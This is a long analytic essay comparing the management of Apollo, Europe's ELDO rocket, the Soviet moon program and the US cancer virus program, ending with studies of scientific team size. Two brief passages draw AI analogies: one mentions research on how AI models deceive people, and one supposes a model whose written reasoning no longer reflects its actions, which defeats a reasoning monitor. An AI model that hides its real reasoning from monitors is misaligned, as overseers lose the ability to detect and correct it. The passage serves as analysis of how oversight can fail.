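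Finally, Low blamed lax control of changes. Morris similarly said at the workshop that before the fire, people had made many changes to save time and done the paperwork afterward, and that nobody had reviewed many of the small ones in detail. As a result, investigators could not determine the spacecraft's exact configuration. They also never identified the exact cause of the fire, so NASA had to look for flaws in several areas at once.

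Strict change control would have helped with some of these problems more than others. The high-pressure oxygen was part of the planned test, so a board that reviewed only changes would have had no particular reason to question it. The flammable materials had accumulated over years, and a board might have stopped some of them, but only if a member had thought to ask how each addition affected the risk of fire. Better records would have made the investigation easier, though there is no evidence that poor records caused the fire. The accident shows that configuration control depends on people recognizing hazards, and that a dangerous design can pass every check of whether the hardware matches the drawings. It does not show that configuration control is useless, since NASA was applying it loosely.

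NASA used the delay to fix much more than the immediate problem. By Kraft's count, it found and corrected 125 faults. The new hatch opened outward and released quickly. Engineers set fire to bundles of wiring, and if the flames did not go out by themselves, they changed the materials or the routing and tried again. Low took over the spacecraft program that April.

Astronauts first flew in an Apollo spacecraft in October 1968, 21 months after the fire. Kraft believed that the pause allowed NASA to meet the deadline, because people finally had time to apply what they had learned on Mercury and Gemini. That may be partly hindsight. But the Saturn V did not fly until almost ten months after the fire, so the accident probably delayed the moon landing by much less than 21 months.

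### Low's board

Low's account in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, written soon after the first landing, is the best record of change control in practice. Between June 1967 and July 1969, his Configuration Control Board met 90 times, or once every eight or nine days, and considered 1,697 changes to the spacecraft, about 19 per meeting. It approved 1,341 of them (79 percent) and rejected 356.

Low started from the premise that any change is undesirable. A change cancels the value of earlier tests and flights, because they tested a slightly different design, and it may have effects that the first analysis misses. Yet his board approved nearly two changes a day for two years. The design was still changing quickly because NASA was designing, testing and flying at the same time. The board's role was to decide on each proposed change and record the decision.

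Lower panels handled minor hardware changes early in development, as well as crew procedures and computer programs. The board handled more significant hardware changes, all hardware changes after a spacecraft was delivered, and any software or procedural change that could affect the schedule or the mission. Its members included the heads of Houston's main technical departments and the contractors' program managers. It also heard from astronauts, flight controllers, doctors, scientists and safety staff.

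Low chaired the meetings and made the final decisions himself, without a vote by the members. According to Kraft, at least once a month the group flew to Grumman in New York for an all-day meeting, then traveled overnight to California and held the same meeting at North American, so everyone knew what was happening at both companies.

The board approved 79 percent of the changes it considered, but this does not by itself show that it was a rubber stamp. According to Low, others had already reviewed the proposals, and only those considered mandatory for flight safety reached him. His figures leave out the proposals that the earlier reviews stopped. If engineers had proposed 5,000 changes, for example, and the earlier reviews had stopped all but 1,697, the approval rate for all proposals would have been 27 percent.

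Low turned down about one in five of the changes that somebody had judged mandatory for safety, so the board did not simply accept an engineer's word that a change was necessary. The numbers do not show whether it rejected the right changes. Low wrote that, looking back, he would change few if any of the board's decisions, but he was judging his own work just after a triumph.

Even with change control, NASA also had to look for faults. Low considered testing the most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Before installing components, NASA shook them and exposed them to heat and cold to find bad workmanship that paperwork would not have revealed, such as badly soldered joints. About 5 percent of components that were otherwise ready to install failed the vibration tests, and about 10 percent failed the thermal tests.

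The first five crewed Apollo flights all met their objectives, but Low counted 116 anomalies on them. NASA had to explain each anomaly and decide what to do about it before the next launch, usually within about six weeks. On Apollo 10, the temperature in one of the fuel cells that generated electricity began to swing up and down. Engineers from NASA and two companies analyzed the system and ran a full test of a fuel cell. They found that small disturbances could set off the swings but that the swings would stay within limits, and they wrote a procedure for stopping them.

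Low thought the same task might have taken a year or more as a research assignment. The deadline probably helped, and so did putting the relevant experts on the problem immediately. But the engineers also had a narrow question, a working fuel cell and a way to test their answer. Research without those advantages might not speed up as much under the same pressure.

### Management, people and money

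In his introduction to Cortright's book, Seamans called Apollo "as much a triumph of organization as of anything else". Most of the managers at the 1989 workshop emphasized other factors. Even Mueller, who had designed much of the organization, called the ability of the people at the centers "the secret of success in NASA".

NASA's Houston staff included both experienced engineers and beginners. The center hired a group of aeronautical engineers from Canada, and for design and development it looked for people with five to ten years of experience. For flight operations Kraft preferred new graduates, because nobody yet knew how to do the job, and in 1969 the average age in his organization was 26. Managers gave their staff difficult tasks and expected them to work out how to do them and to report their own mistakes. Howard Tindall, who planned how to fly the missions, said the worst kind of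 colleague was one who found a hidden problem and did not mention it.

Before Apollo, NASA's staff had learned to deal with contractors and run flights on Mercury. On Gemini they learned to bring two spacecraft together in orbit, which the lunar landing required. Gemini also funded the development of the fuel cells that Apollo used. Experience was not always enough to prevent mistakes, such as using the insulation that burned in the Apollo 1 fire. Still, a new organization with the same manual would have had much more to learn.

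The participants disagreed about whether money had ever limited them. Tindall said it had not, while Morris said it had, increasingly from 1964 on. They agreed that NASA could pay for whatever it considered necessary, and Morris said it always had the money to investigate a failure until the engineers understood it.

Apollo succeeded partly because the system was designed to need less management. Only about 100 wires connected the Saturn rocket to the spacecraft, and Low said that one man could understand all of them and the effects of a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he guessed, the job would have taken a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people. If any wire might affect any other, the number of pairs to check rises about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500, which supports his lower figure. The simple boundary let two large organizations work fairly independently,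 without a board to settle everything between them.

The managers' recollections have their own bias. Most had been engineers, they were speaking the day after the twentieth anniversary of the landing, and several were unhappy with how bureaucratic NASA had since become. They may have underrated procedures they had come to take for granted, though Morris thought the stricter change control after the fire had helped the program mature much faster.

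The fire is the best evidence on this question. In January 1967 NASA already had able people, plenty of money, experience from Mercury and Gemini, central authority and a manual, but these did not prevent three deaths. Afterward, people applied the rules more strictly, and NASA changed the materials, the hatch, the test procedures and the manager in charge of the spacecraft. The later flights went well, but because these changes happened at the same time, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Low's board.

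## Europe's Europa rocket and the Soviet moon program: large efforts with divided authority

Two programs of the 1960s, the Soviet moon program and Europe's Europa rocket, can show how a large rocket program fares without the strong central office that Apollo had for most of its life. Both divided the work among organizations that could ignore one another. On 3 July 1969, seventeen days before the first Moon landing, the Soviet N1 moon rocket fell back onto its launch pad and exploded. The same day, the much smaller Europa failed for the fourth time in a row. Both programs also had problems unrelated to who was in charge.

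### A rocket in national parts

Britain developed Blue Streak as a nuclear missile but cancelled it in April 1960, when newer missiles could launch much faster. It then offered Blue Streak as the first stage of a European satellite launcher, to save some of its investment and to show that it would be a good partner in the Common Market. France agreed to build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium supplied a guidance station, the Netherlands radio links and Australia the launch site. The seven countries formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO).

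Each government ran its own part. *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993) explains that a member state could place the contracts for its share under its own rules and charge the cost to the organization. ELDO's secretariat could sign a contract only if the government of the country doing the work agreed. A 1964 draft of the contract rules gave the secretariat a "decisional role" when two countries' work proved incompatible, but the members changed this to a "role of persuasion".

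Each country also hoped to learn its neighbors' technology while protecting its own, and Johnson writes that the countries limited access to the data the secretariat needed to fit the rocket together.

The first time the Germans and Italians connected their parts, the connecting rings had different diameters. A harder problem arose between the British first stage and the French second stage. To separate two stages, a rocket has to fire explosive charges in exact coordination with the signals that control its fuel valves and pumps. On Europa, the sequence of electrical signals at separation caused complex interactions between the two stages' electrical systems, which led to a failure.

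Within a year of ELDO's official start, its members recognized what they called the interface problem and formed an Industrial Integrating Group to solve it, but the group could not overcome the poor communication. Johnson found that every ELDO flight involving more than one stage failed, all but one because of interface difficulties. ELDO also tried some American management methods, but it lacked the authority to apply them consistently, and procedures for agreeing on interfaces do little good if the parties can disregard the result.

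Little had changed by the flight of November 1971. Krige, in *The European space system*, cites an eyewitness who said that each stage arrived at the launch site with its own national team, which had written its own computer programs to monitor it. The rocket exploded two and a half minutes after takeoff. According to Badenoch, in *Europe goes up with a bang*, the investigators blamed the way the parts fitted together, not the parts themselves. A British company had supplied guidance and control units without explaining them. The German team that installed the units did not understand them and took no responsibility for whether they worked.

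Under ELDO's rules, each of the three countries had a stage to improve, but nobody had the power to fix the joints between stages. Good work on the stages could not make up for this. Suppose each stage works 90 percent of the time and each of the two joints works 50 percent of the time. The whole rocket then works 0.9³ × 0.5², or 18 percent, of the time. Perfecting all three stages raises the figure only to 25 percent, while perfecting the joints instead raises it to 73 percent.

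### How much of this was management?

Blue Streak flew alone three times in 1964 and 1965. The first flight ended six seconds early because fuel sloshed in the tanks, and the other two went well. The contrast with the later flights fits the management explanation, but Blue Streak was also the most mature part of the rocket. West Germany had to start almost from nothing, and new upper stages would probably have failed several times under any management. The causes of the failures are stronger evidence. Inexperience can explain an engine that does not ignite, but two rings of different sizes suggest that nobody had made both sides work from the same drawing.

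A lack of money doesn't explain the rings well either, since checking a measurement costs almost nothing. ELDO's original budget was $196 million, about 1 percent of what Apollo cost, though Krige reports that it later grew almost fourfold. But ELDO was only trying to put about a ton into low orbit, a far more modest goal than Apollo's.

Weak political purpose did more damage. France vetoed Britain's application to the Common Market in January 1963, which left Britain paying almost 39 percent of the bill for a project that had lost much of its point. ELDO's founding agreement did not specify what the rocket would launch, and by the mid-1960s the valuable payloads were communications satellites, which needed a much higher orbit than Europa could reach. In 1966 Britain threatened to leave, arguing that the rocket would be obsolete by the time it was finished. A central manager could not have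 restored Britain's interest, because Britain no longer needed the rocket.

The members also took two years to ratify the agreement, and a British parliamentary committee considered this delay the biggest single reason the program fell behind.

Divided authority did make it harder to respond to these problems. In 1965 a working group looked for a cheaper way to build a more powerful rocket. According to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000), most of its members wanted to leave out the French second stage. This would have saved about $50 million, removed a troublesome joint, and produced a launcher slightly better than a successful American one. The French members refused, because French companies would have lost their work and France would have had no important part in the first orbital flights. At NASA, a program director could have dropped a stage over a contractor's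 objections, but ELDO needed the contractor's government to agree.

The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi had predicted much of this in 1961. He warned that stages made in different countries would be hard to match, that disputes would follow if they did not fit, and that the rocket would be out of date by the time it was ready. Amaldi had a stake in the matter, since Italian scientists wanted to build their own space program with NASA's help. But his warning is better evidence than the many later explanations, because he could not have fitted it to the outcome.

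### What Europe changed

ELDO's sister organization, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), built scientific satellites, could sign its own contracts, and had a director general with executive powers. It also learned directly from NASA. When ESRO began working with the Goddard center, the American project manager asked in the first letter to start immediately on the interface between the European satellite and its American rocket. In 1973 ELDO's members decided to close it, and the two organizations merged to form the European Space Agency (ESA). Johnson reports that ESRO and ESA borrowed extensively from NASA and its contractors, whose methods by then included written interface agreements and formal control of design changes. He considers these methods, adapted to European conditions, a key reason for ESA's success.

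Europe also divided authority differently for its next rocket, Ariane. Countries could choose which programs to join, and the leading country in an expensive program paid most of the cost and kept overall responsibility for management. France led Ariane, which first flew successfully in 1979.

This comparison comes close to testing the effect of central authority, because the task and several of the partners stayed the same while the management changed. It isn't a clean test, because French engineers had gained experience on Europa and France wanted an independent launcher much more than Britain ever had. Krige thinks the French learned from ELDO how not to manage a large project, but he also warns against treating ELDO's closure as only a result of its failed launches. France's decision to lead a new rocket, an American decision to cancel a joint project, and British pressure for a single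 agency all contributed to the closure.

The change did not solve the problem permanently. After the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996, the investigators recommended "clear-cut authority and responsibility" and simple interfaces between the partners, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

### The Soviet designers

*Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes a Soviet space program that worked more like a market than a planned economy, with weak central control. Large design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, competed for state contracts. A Military-Industrial Commission was supposed to choose among their proposals. Its officials knew missiles but little about space travel, and they feared offending the designers' political patrons, so they often approved several projects for the same purpose.

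Three designers mattered most to the moon program. Sergei Korolev had launched the first satellite and was developing the N1. Valentin Glushko was the country's leading rocket engine designer. Vladimir Chelomei was a newer rival who, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, had risen by hiring the son of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

Korolev and Glushko fell out over the N1's propellants. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which could lift more for the same weight of propellant. But liquid oxygen boils at −183°C, which makes it awkward to store. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a fuel called UDMH. Both are toxic and less efficient, but they ignite on contact, and a missile can stand ready with them in its tanks. Glushko had good reason to be wary of oxygen because his last attempt at a large single-chamber oxygen engine had produced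 a series of explosions on the test stand. He also had a commercial reason to favor storable propellants, since the military was buying his other engines for its missiles.

In July 1962 a commission of scientists, officers and engineers under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks reviewing the arguments. Korolev's figures put UDMH at 2,143 rubles a ton and kerosene at 80. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev's choice, but Glushko refused to make the engines. Khrushchev tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed.

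The Soviet Union could reach a decision but did not enforce it. Glushko's money came from missile contracts, and nobody wanted to risk those for a moon rocket.

An earlier dispute suggests that the state could enforce a decision when it cared enough about the project. In late 1959 Korolev tried to replace Glushko as the engine supplier for a military missile. The ministry in charge kept Glushko on and forbade Korolev to test anyone else's engines for it. The moon program may therefore have suffered as much from low priority as from a poor chain of command.

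### Which Soviet failures came from the divisions?

The split directly harmed the program. Korolev gave the job of building the N1's engines to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose organization built aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine. Most of the best test facilities were busy with Glushko's missile engines, and Kuznetsov got few resources, and got them late. Glushko joined Chelomei in promoting a competing moon rocket. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* reports that in 1967, with more than 500 organizations already working on the N1, the leadership approved the competing project, which it cancelled soon afterward. The Soviets also planned the flight around the moon separately from the landing, with a different spacecraft and rocket, although they could have combined the two.

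Competition between methods had helped the Manhattan Project, where General Groves could cancel one and combine others. In the Soviet program, the losers could carry on and use up resources the winner needed.

The Soviet moon program also failed for reasons that had little to do with these divisions. Khrushchev did not approve a landing until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had set Apollo's goal. Money was short because the Soviet Union was trying to match the American nuclear arsenal, and two successive defense ministers opposed going to the moon at all. Korolev died in January 1966, and his successor had less influence.

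The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before its first stage had finished burning, so it never reached the point in flight where Europa's stages had interfered with each other. The first stage had 30 engines because each of Kuznetsov's engines produced only about 150 tons of thrust, compared with about 690 for each of the Saturn V's. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 will work 74 percent of the time, while the Saturn V's five will all work 95 percent of the time. A rocket can be designed to survive the loss of an engine, but making so many work together was still a serious problem. Glushko's own proposal assumed 24 engines, so the quarrel did not create this problem, although his engines would have been easier to start together.

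Engineers could have studied this problem by firing the whole first stage on the ground, but the program never built a stand for that, mainly to save time and money. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's longtime deputies, objected so strongly that the two men screamed at each other and Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Voskresensky resigned in 1964. He was right, but Korolev had enough authority to overrule him, which shows how giving one person control over a program also increases the effect of that person's mistakes.

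Siddiqi's conclusion that the choice of Kuznetsov over Glushko doomed the N1 may be too strong. Kuznetsov's team eventually qualified the engine for flight, and an American company launched a rocket with two of them in 2013. When Glushko took over Korolev's old organization in 1974, he proposed new giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen after all. Only one flew, in the late 1980s. He was in less of a hurry by then, but his pace gives little reason to think that forcing him to cooperate in 1962 would have put a Soviet cosmonaut on the moon first. A firmer central authority would probably have given the N1 better engines and more testing, but probably wouldn't have made up for the late start.

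People often cite the Soviet atomic bomb project to show what the country could do under central direction. The project had little internal competition, but it also had almost unlimited resources, so either could explain its success. Korolev's earlier rocket, the R-7, is more informative because it shows that voluntary cooperation can substitute for central authority while it lasts. The R-7 launched the first satellite using Glushko's engines, when the two men still worked together.

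### When would the same be true of research?

In both programs, divided authority did harm where one group's work depended on another's. The German stage was useless if it did not match the parts around it, and Korolev's rocket could not fly without another group's engines. Much research does not require such coordination. For example, two laboratories can study how AI models deceive people without agreeing on anything first. If one is wrong, the other's result usually still stands, and a third laboratory can use whatever it finds helpful. Independent groups may, however, duplicate work or miss useful combinations.

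The lesson from Europa would apply to a research field if its results had to work together in a single system that fails when any two are incompatible, and if the people producing them had reasons to hide details the others needed. Suppose one company trains a model and another supplies software that monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the first company changes its training so that the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, and doesn't tell the second, the model and the monitor can each pass their own tests but provide no protection when combined. The monitor's makers would then be in much the same position as the German team that installed the British units.

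The need for a central authority also depends on how soon people can discover that their parts don't work together, and how much they lose in finding out. ELDO had eleven flights in seven and a half years, and each failure destroyed a rocket. Researchers who can combine their software in an afternoon and try again the next day need a central authority much less, provided that the mismatch shows up in their tests. If it appears only after a powerful system is in use, they are closer to ELDO's position.

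In the Soviet program, Kuznetsov fell behind partly because a rival's work filled the test stands. Research groups that depend on the same scarce equipment, or on access that only a competitor can give, could have the same trouble even if they work on separate questions and their results never have to fit together.

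## Managed research without a known design: the US cancer virus program and studies of scientific teams

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute tried to plan a scientific discovery with methods adapted from the Polaris missile program. Its officials wanted to find a virus that causes leukemia in people and then make a vaccine against it, although nobody had shown that such a virus existed. According to Scheffler's history of the search, *A Contagious Cause* (2019), the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer virus research over the next fifteen years, and the effort was larger than the Human Genome Project.

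### The case for a virus

The officials had some reason for hope. By 1953 Ludwik Gross had given mice leukemia by injecting them with cell-free extracts that contained a virus, and within a few years researchers had found several more viruses that cause cancer in animals. Vaccines had recently brought polio under control. A cluster of leukemia cases among children at a parish school near Chicago looked to some doctors like an outbreak of infectious disease. But many specialists were unconvinced, and Scheffler (2019) writes in *Protecting children*, an essay on the program, that it went ahead while cancer specialists were still denying that human cancer viruses existed.

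In July 1964 the institute's director, Kenneth Endicott, set out the evidence in a memorandum asking for an extra $10 million. Carl Baker, who helped draft it, reprints it in his history of the program, *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Researchers using electron microscopes had seen particles resembling the mouse virus in the blood of 8 out of about 50 children with leukemia, and in none of 86 healthy people. Two of three monkeys injected with cells from a human lymphoma had developed what looked like the same cancer. But Endicott also reported that similar bone lesions had since appeared in uninjected monkeys.

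None of this showed that a virus caused leukemia in people, since a particle in a patient's blood could be harmless or could have come from somewhere else. Contamination was common. When a contractor tested 102 cell cultures from 16 laboratories in 1963, a quarter were contaminated.

Some of the institute's advisers doubted that anyone could plan such a discovery. At a 1962 meeting, the virologist Frank Horsfall warned that there might be no satisfactory systematic way to discover the unknown, and said that scientific advances had historically come from individual effort. Ray Bryan, who chaired the meeting, replied that the institute could at least make discovery more likely by freeing investigators from routine tasks.

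### The convergence technique

Once Congress had provided the money, Endicott told Baker and his colleague Louis Carrese to plan the program. Together with the virologist Frank Rauscher, they shut themselves away for three weeks in September 1964 and drew a network of the whole effort. Carrese and Baker (1967), in *The Convergence Technique*, described the method for other planners. It works roughly as follows:

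1. Planners write down the program's objective and the assumption it rests on.
2. They divide the work into major elements and individual projects. They then arrange these by "research logic", which means working out what somebody has to know or possess before the next step can begin.
3. In a matrix, they match the projects with the people, materials, equipment, buildings and money that each one needs.
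4. They mark decision points in the network. For each one, they state the criteria for going ahead and the information that managers will need to apply them.
5. As results arrive, managers send data and materials to the parts of the program that need them, and revise the network.

Carrese and Baker did not adopt the tight network used in PERT, the Polaris scheduling method, because they thought the nature of research ruled out a precise completion date for every project. This was sensible, but they kept the sequence of steps, and putting steps in the right order also requires knowing a good deal about the answer.

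The 1964 network had two lines of work. One ran from the causes of leukemia to its prevention and control, and the other covered producing and testing candidate viruses and vaccines. The planners therefore put vaccine production on their chart before anyone had found the virus. They also recorded their main assumption that some kind of human leukemia could not arise without a virus, and that the virus stayed in the patient's body afterward.

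Writing the assumption down was good practice, but the network apparently included no scheduled point for questioning it. Baker describes the decision points as choices needed to move the program along. The planners added "monitoring points" only later, in their plan for the institute's drug program. These required managers to decide periodically whether the program's structure should change.

The institute told Congress that it would spend the first $10 million like this:

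| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tissue cultures, viruses, reagents and other supplies | $3.8 million |
| Special rooms for handling dangerous material | $1.5 million |
| Studies of viruses in animals | $1.5 million |
| Clinical research | $1.4 million |
| Epidemiology and field work | $1.0 million |
| Instruments and engineering | $0.8 million |

About 61 percent of the money was for supplies, rooms and instruments, most of which would be useful to virologists whether or not a human leukemia virus existed. Their general usefulness turned out to matter more than the network did.

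### Contracts instead of grants

The institute had traditionally paid for outside research with grants. Under a grant system, scientists propose projects, other scientists rank the proposals, and the government supports the best ones without specifying the result. For the virus program, the institute used contracts, in which the government decides what it wants and pays somebody to deliver it.

Baker's office argued that some central control was necessary because one contractor's work might depend on another's output. For example, a laboratory could not test for a virus until another had produced the antibodies. Contracts also let the institute get around limits on hiring. It had asked for 90 new staff positions for the program and received far fewer.

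Doubts about this arrangement came early. In February 1965, a committee reviewing the National Institutes of Health, the cancer institute's parent agency, for the White House judged the grants and the government's own laboratories favorably but raised questions about the contract programs. These doubts were unexpected because the committee's chairman was Dean Wooldridge, whose company had done the systems engineering for the Atlas missile.

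The virus program kept growing anyway. Its annual budget rose from $10 million to $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million the year after, according to *Special Virus Cancer Program*, an article in *Science* by the journalist Wade (1971). Three branch chiefs each controlled at least $6 million, the amount that the main federal panel for virology grants awarded in 1971.

Panels that included outside scientists were supposed to review the contracts. Wade listed the nine members of the panel for Robert Huebner, the most prominent branch chief. Five held contracts from Huebner, one held a contract from another branch chief, two worked for the institute, and one was independent. According to a member of one panel, anyone who voted against a contract had to justify the vote in writing, while an abstention counted with the majority.

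Most of the critics Wade quoted were anonymous, and many probably wanted the program's money to go to grants, so their remarks about mediocre contractors deserve some skepticism. The membership of Huebner's panel is much stronger evidence, because anyone could check it.

The program also had less central authority than its charts suggested. Several people told Wade that its formal head, John Moloney, could not control Huebner, who was close to Baker, by then the institute's director. Wade thought that Huebner's part of the program operated largely independently of the part run by administrators. Active scientists regarded the charts as "a harmless absurdity", similar to how Polaris engineers had treated PERT.

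So the program is better evidence about planning and contracts than about the kind of authority General Groves had over the atomic bomb project. Someone who favors central direction could fairly say the institute never quite tried it. But Huebner directed his own part of the program firmly, and the complaint about that part was that it put nearly all its effort into a single theory.

### Three viruses in six months

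In the second half of 1971, three teams with money from the program announced that they had probably found a human cancer virus. A Houston team was first. Huebner's side of the program soon concluded that the Houston virus came from mice and had contaminated the cell culture, although independent tests made this less certain. In December a team at the University of Southern California announced a virus that had appeared after it grew human cancer cells in cats, and rivals called it a cat virus. A team at Georgetown University responded directly by announcing its own candidate. Both teams made their December announcements before publishing in a scientific journal.

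None of these candidates turned out to be the virus the program was looking for. The convergence technique called for written criteria at every major decision, but the rival groups had no common standard for announcing a human cancer virus. The managers had promised Congress a virus and the teams were competing to supply it, which made it hard to judge ambiguous evidence well. When a missile explodes on the launch pad, the failure is obvious, but it can take months to establish that a supposed human virus came from a mouse.

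### The Zinder report and the managers' reply

In 1973 the institute's advisory board asked nine scientists under Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) quotes their findings at length. In fiscal 1972 the program distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. The rest of the institute's virology funding was $7 million, spread over 100 grants averaging $70,000.

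The committee confirmed that most reviewers were also contractors, and found that until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own contracts. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. It also complained that the program's targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so that the program seemed to have become "an end in itself".

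Zinder's committee considered the amount of funding appropriate and thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers. But it objected to the managers' belief that scientists already knew enough to control such cancers fairly soon.

They also wanted to keep part of the program, which supplied standardized viruses, cells and animals, and paid for screening work that could never have won a grant. The committee recommended offering these materials to every qualified scientist, since some outsiders had been unable to get them. It wanted the institute to end all existing contracts over three years, open the program to new proposals, and give outside scientists a majority on the review panels.

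Moloney and his colleagues replied that June, arguing that the program added to ordinary grants and did not replace them (Cancer History Project, 1974). They said that grants, by law, supported work the investigator chose, so the government had to use contracts for research it specified. They denied that personal ties influenced awards, saying that 14 reviewers rated each project by secret ballot. They also denied ever having thought the problem would be easy.

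That last claim is hard to reconcile with Endicott's 1964 memorandum, in which he wrote that results to date "strongly indicate" success in growing a human leukemia virus. The secret ballot is not very reassuring either, because it protects reviewers from pressure but doesn't address the conflict of interest of those who hold contracts themselves.

The managers credited the contracts with supporting 2,290 people and producing 1,183 publications in fiscal 1972, but Baker gives a total of 604 publications for 1972, about half of them still in press. The two counts presumably follow different rules, and neither measures progress toward a vaccine. As concessions, the managers promised an advisory committee of scientists from outside the program and a new review committee, with outsiders in the majority at every meeting.

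### What the program produced

The program ended in 1978 without a vaccine. By then researchers had learned a great deal about how cancer starts, and historians disagree with the program's early critics about how much credit it deserves.

One important advance was the discovery of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy their RNA genes into DNA. Neither of its discoverers, Howard Temin and David Baltimore, was receiving money from the program at the time, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus. The program later supplied $4.5 million worth of virus to people studying the enzyme. Huebner told Wade that the program was speeding up discovery ten or twenty times. Another insider thought that everything the program had done could have been done through grants for between a sixth and a tenth of the cost.

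The other advance undermined the program's goal. Huebner and his colleague George Todaro proposed that cells inherit cancer-causing genes, which they called oncogenes, and that radiation, chemicals or aging can switch them on. If so, most cancer is not an infection that a vaccine could prevent. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that the cancer gene in a chicken virus had a counterpart in the DNA of normal birds. The virus had picked up the gene from a cell, whereas Huebner had thought that some oncogenes originally came from viruses.

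*State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) argues that the program led directly to the oncogene theory, which historians used to treat as a break with the search for viruses. The program's managers had to answer for both scientific results and public health goals, and according to the paper this pressure helped to change the theory as well as the experiments. Scheffler told MIT News that the program "didn't find the human cancer virus" but "invented a new idea of how cancer is caused".

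The tools also helped with AIDS, which is caused by a retrovirus. Baker quotes Stephen O'Brien, a geneticist who worked at the institute, as saying the program made it possible to recognize the virus and understand how it worked. Both men had reason to defend their institution. In *Cancer Genes*, Vogt (2026) gives a broader account in which decades of work on bird and mammal retroviruses led to the discovery of oncogenes, some of which became the basis of successful drugs. In that account, the program was one contributor among several.

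The critics may well have been right that grants would have produced most of the individual discoveries, but their argument is weaker for the supplies. A scientist on a small grant has little reason to produce standardized virus for everybody else. Baker recalls that most virologists doubted that commercial firms could make large amounts of good enough quality, but the program had firms do it. Even Wade called the program's early provision for mass production farsighted.

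Planning therefore worked best on the part of the program closest to building a known design. Managers could specify a pure batch of virus, order it, and test whether the supplier had delivered it, but they could not do this with the cause of leukemia. Bryan had told Horsfall in 1962 that the institute could take over the routine work, and that answer was a better guide to what management could achieve than the network drawn two years later.

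Contracts could also end a line of research quickly. In *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of a colleague, a participant recalls surveying cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, which cause tumors in hamsters. The results were negative, and because the funding was for that specific question, the group moved quickly to retroviruses. A scientist with a reputation built on adenoviruses and a renewable grant might have taken longer to stop studying them.

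### A premise that failure could not refute

The planners' assumption was, strictly speaking, correct. The review *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* recounts that researchers found a human retrovirus, HTLV-1, in 1980, and that others linked it to a rare adult leukemia a year later. In 1983 scientists identified two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, and a vaccine against such viruses now prevents that cancer. Scheffler cites estimates that viruses cause nearly one in six cancers worldwide.

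But the program's managers had hoped to prevent leukemia in general, especially childhood leukemia, and had not planned the program around a rare leukemia or cervical cancer. A virus that causes one uncommon type of leukemia was of little use for that purpose. The managers had written down the weakest claim that would justify a search, although the value of the program they built depended on a much stronger one.

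The weaker claim also had the disadvantage that no result could count against it. If a search of a thousand patients finds no virus, the virus may be in the next patient, or the test may have missed it. Bryan wrote in 1963 that several years of failure would be a reason to reconsider the approach, though they would not prove that human leukemia had no viral cause. Eight years later the program still had no confirmed virus, and its budget had grown to almost five times its original size.

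At Los Alamos in 1944, by contrast, a measurement of spontaneous fission was enough to rule out a gun-type plutonium bomb. The cancer planners could have looked for a similar result by making a prediction that might fail, for instance that a given test would find the same virus in at least a third of children with acute leukemia and in almost no healthy children. If a good test had found it in only 2 percent of the children with leukemia, they would have had a reason to stop preparing for a vaccine, whatever they thought about rarer leukemias.

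Funding many contracts did little to protect the program against a mistaken premise, because most of the contracts shared it. Money spent on things that would stay useful if the premise failed gave better protection. An AI alignment research program could likewise fund good tools for running experiments on models, which would be useful even if a favored theory proved wrong.

### Do small or flat teams do better?

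The virus program is one case, and its managers made mistakes that others might avoid. Researchers have also used publication records to compare millions of teams, which avoids studying only famous projects but introduces other problems.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used later citations to separate work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one. For each paper, they counted three groups of later papers: those that cite it but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*). The disruption score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point.

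Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

As teams grew from one member to 50, the typical paper fell by 70 percentiles in this ranking, software by 50 and patents by 30. Much of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so a preference for working alone among more original scientists could explain only part of it.

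A serious weakness of the score is that it depends on how often later papers cite a paper's references. If the paper in the example had cited more widely used sources, so that 420 later papers cited only its references, its score would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.08 with no change in how anybody used the paper itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that reference lists have grown longer over time, which lowers scores for reasons unrelated to innovation. When they reanalyzed the relationship with team size, it was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. The original finding is therefore a weak basis for deciding how large a research team should be.

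Team size is also a poor indicator of who is in charge. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 self-reports of what authors had contributed to their papers. They classed some members as leaders, who directed the research and presented it, and others as support. They then calculated the share of leaders in each team, which is 0.2 for a team of ten with two leaders. They used patterns in these reports to estimate the same share for more than 16 million other papers.

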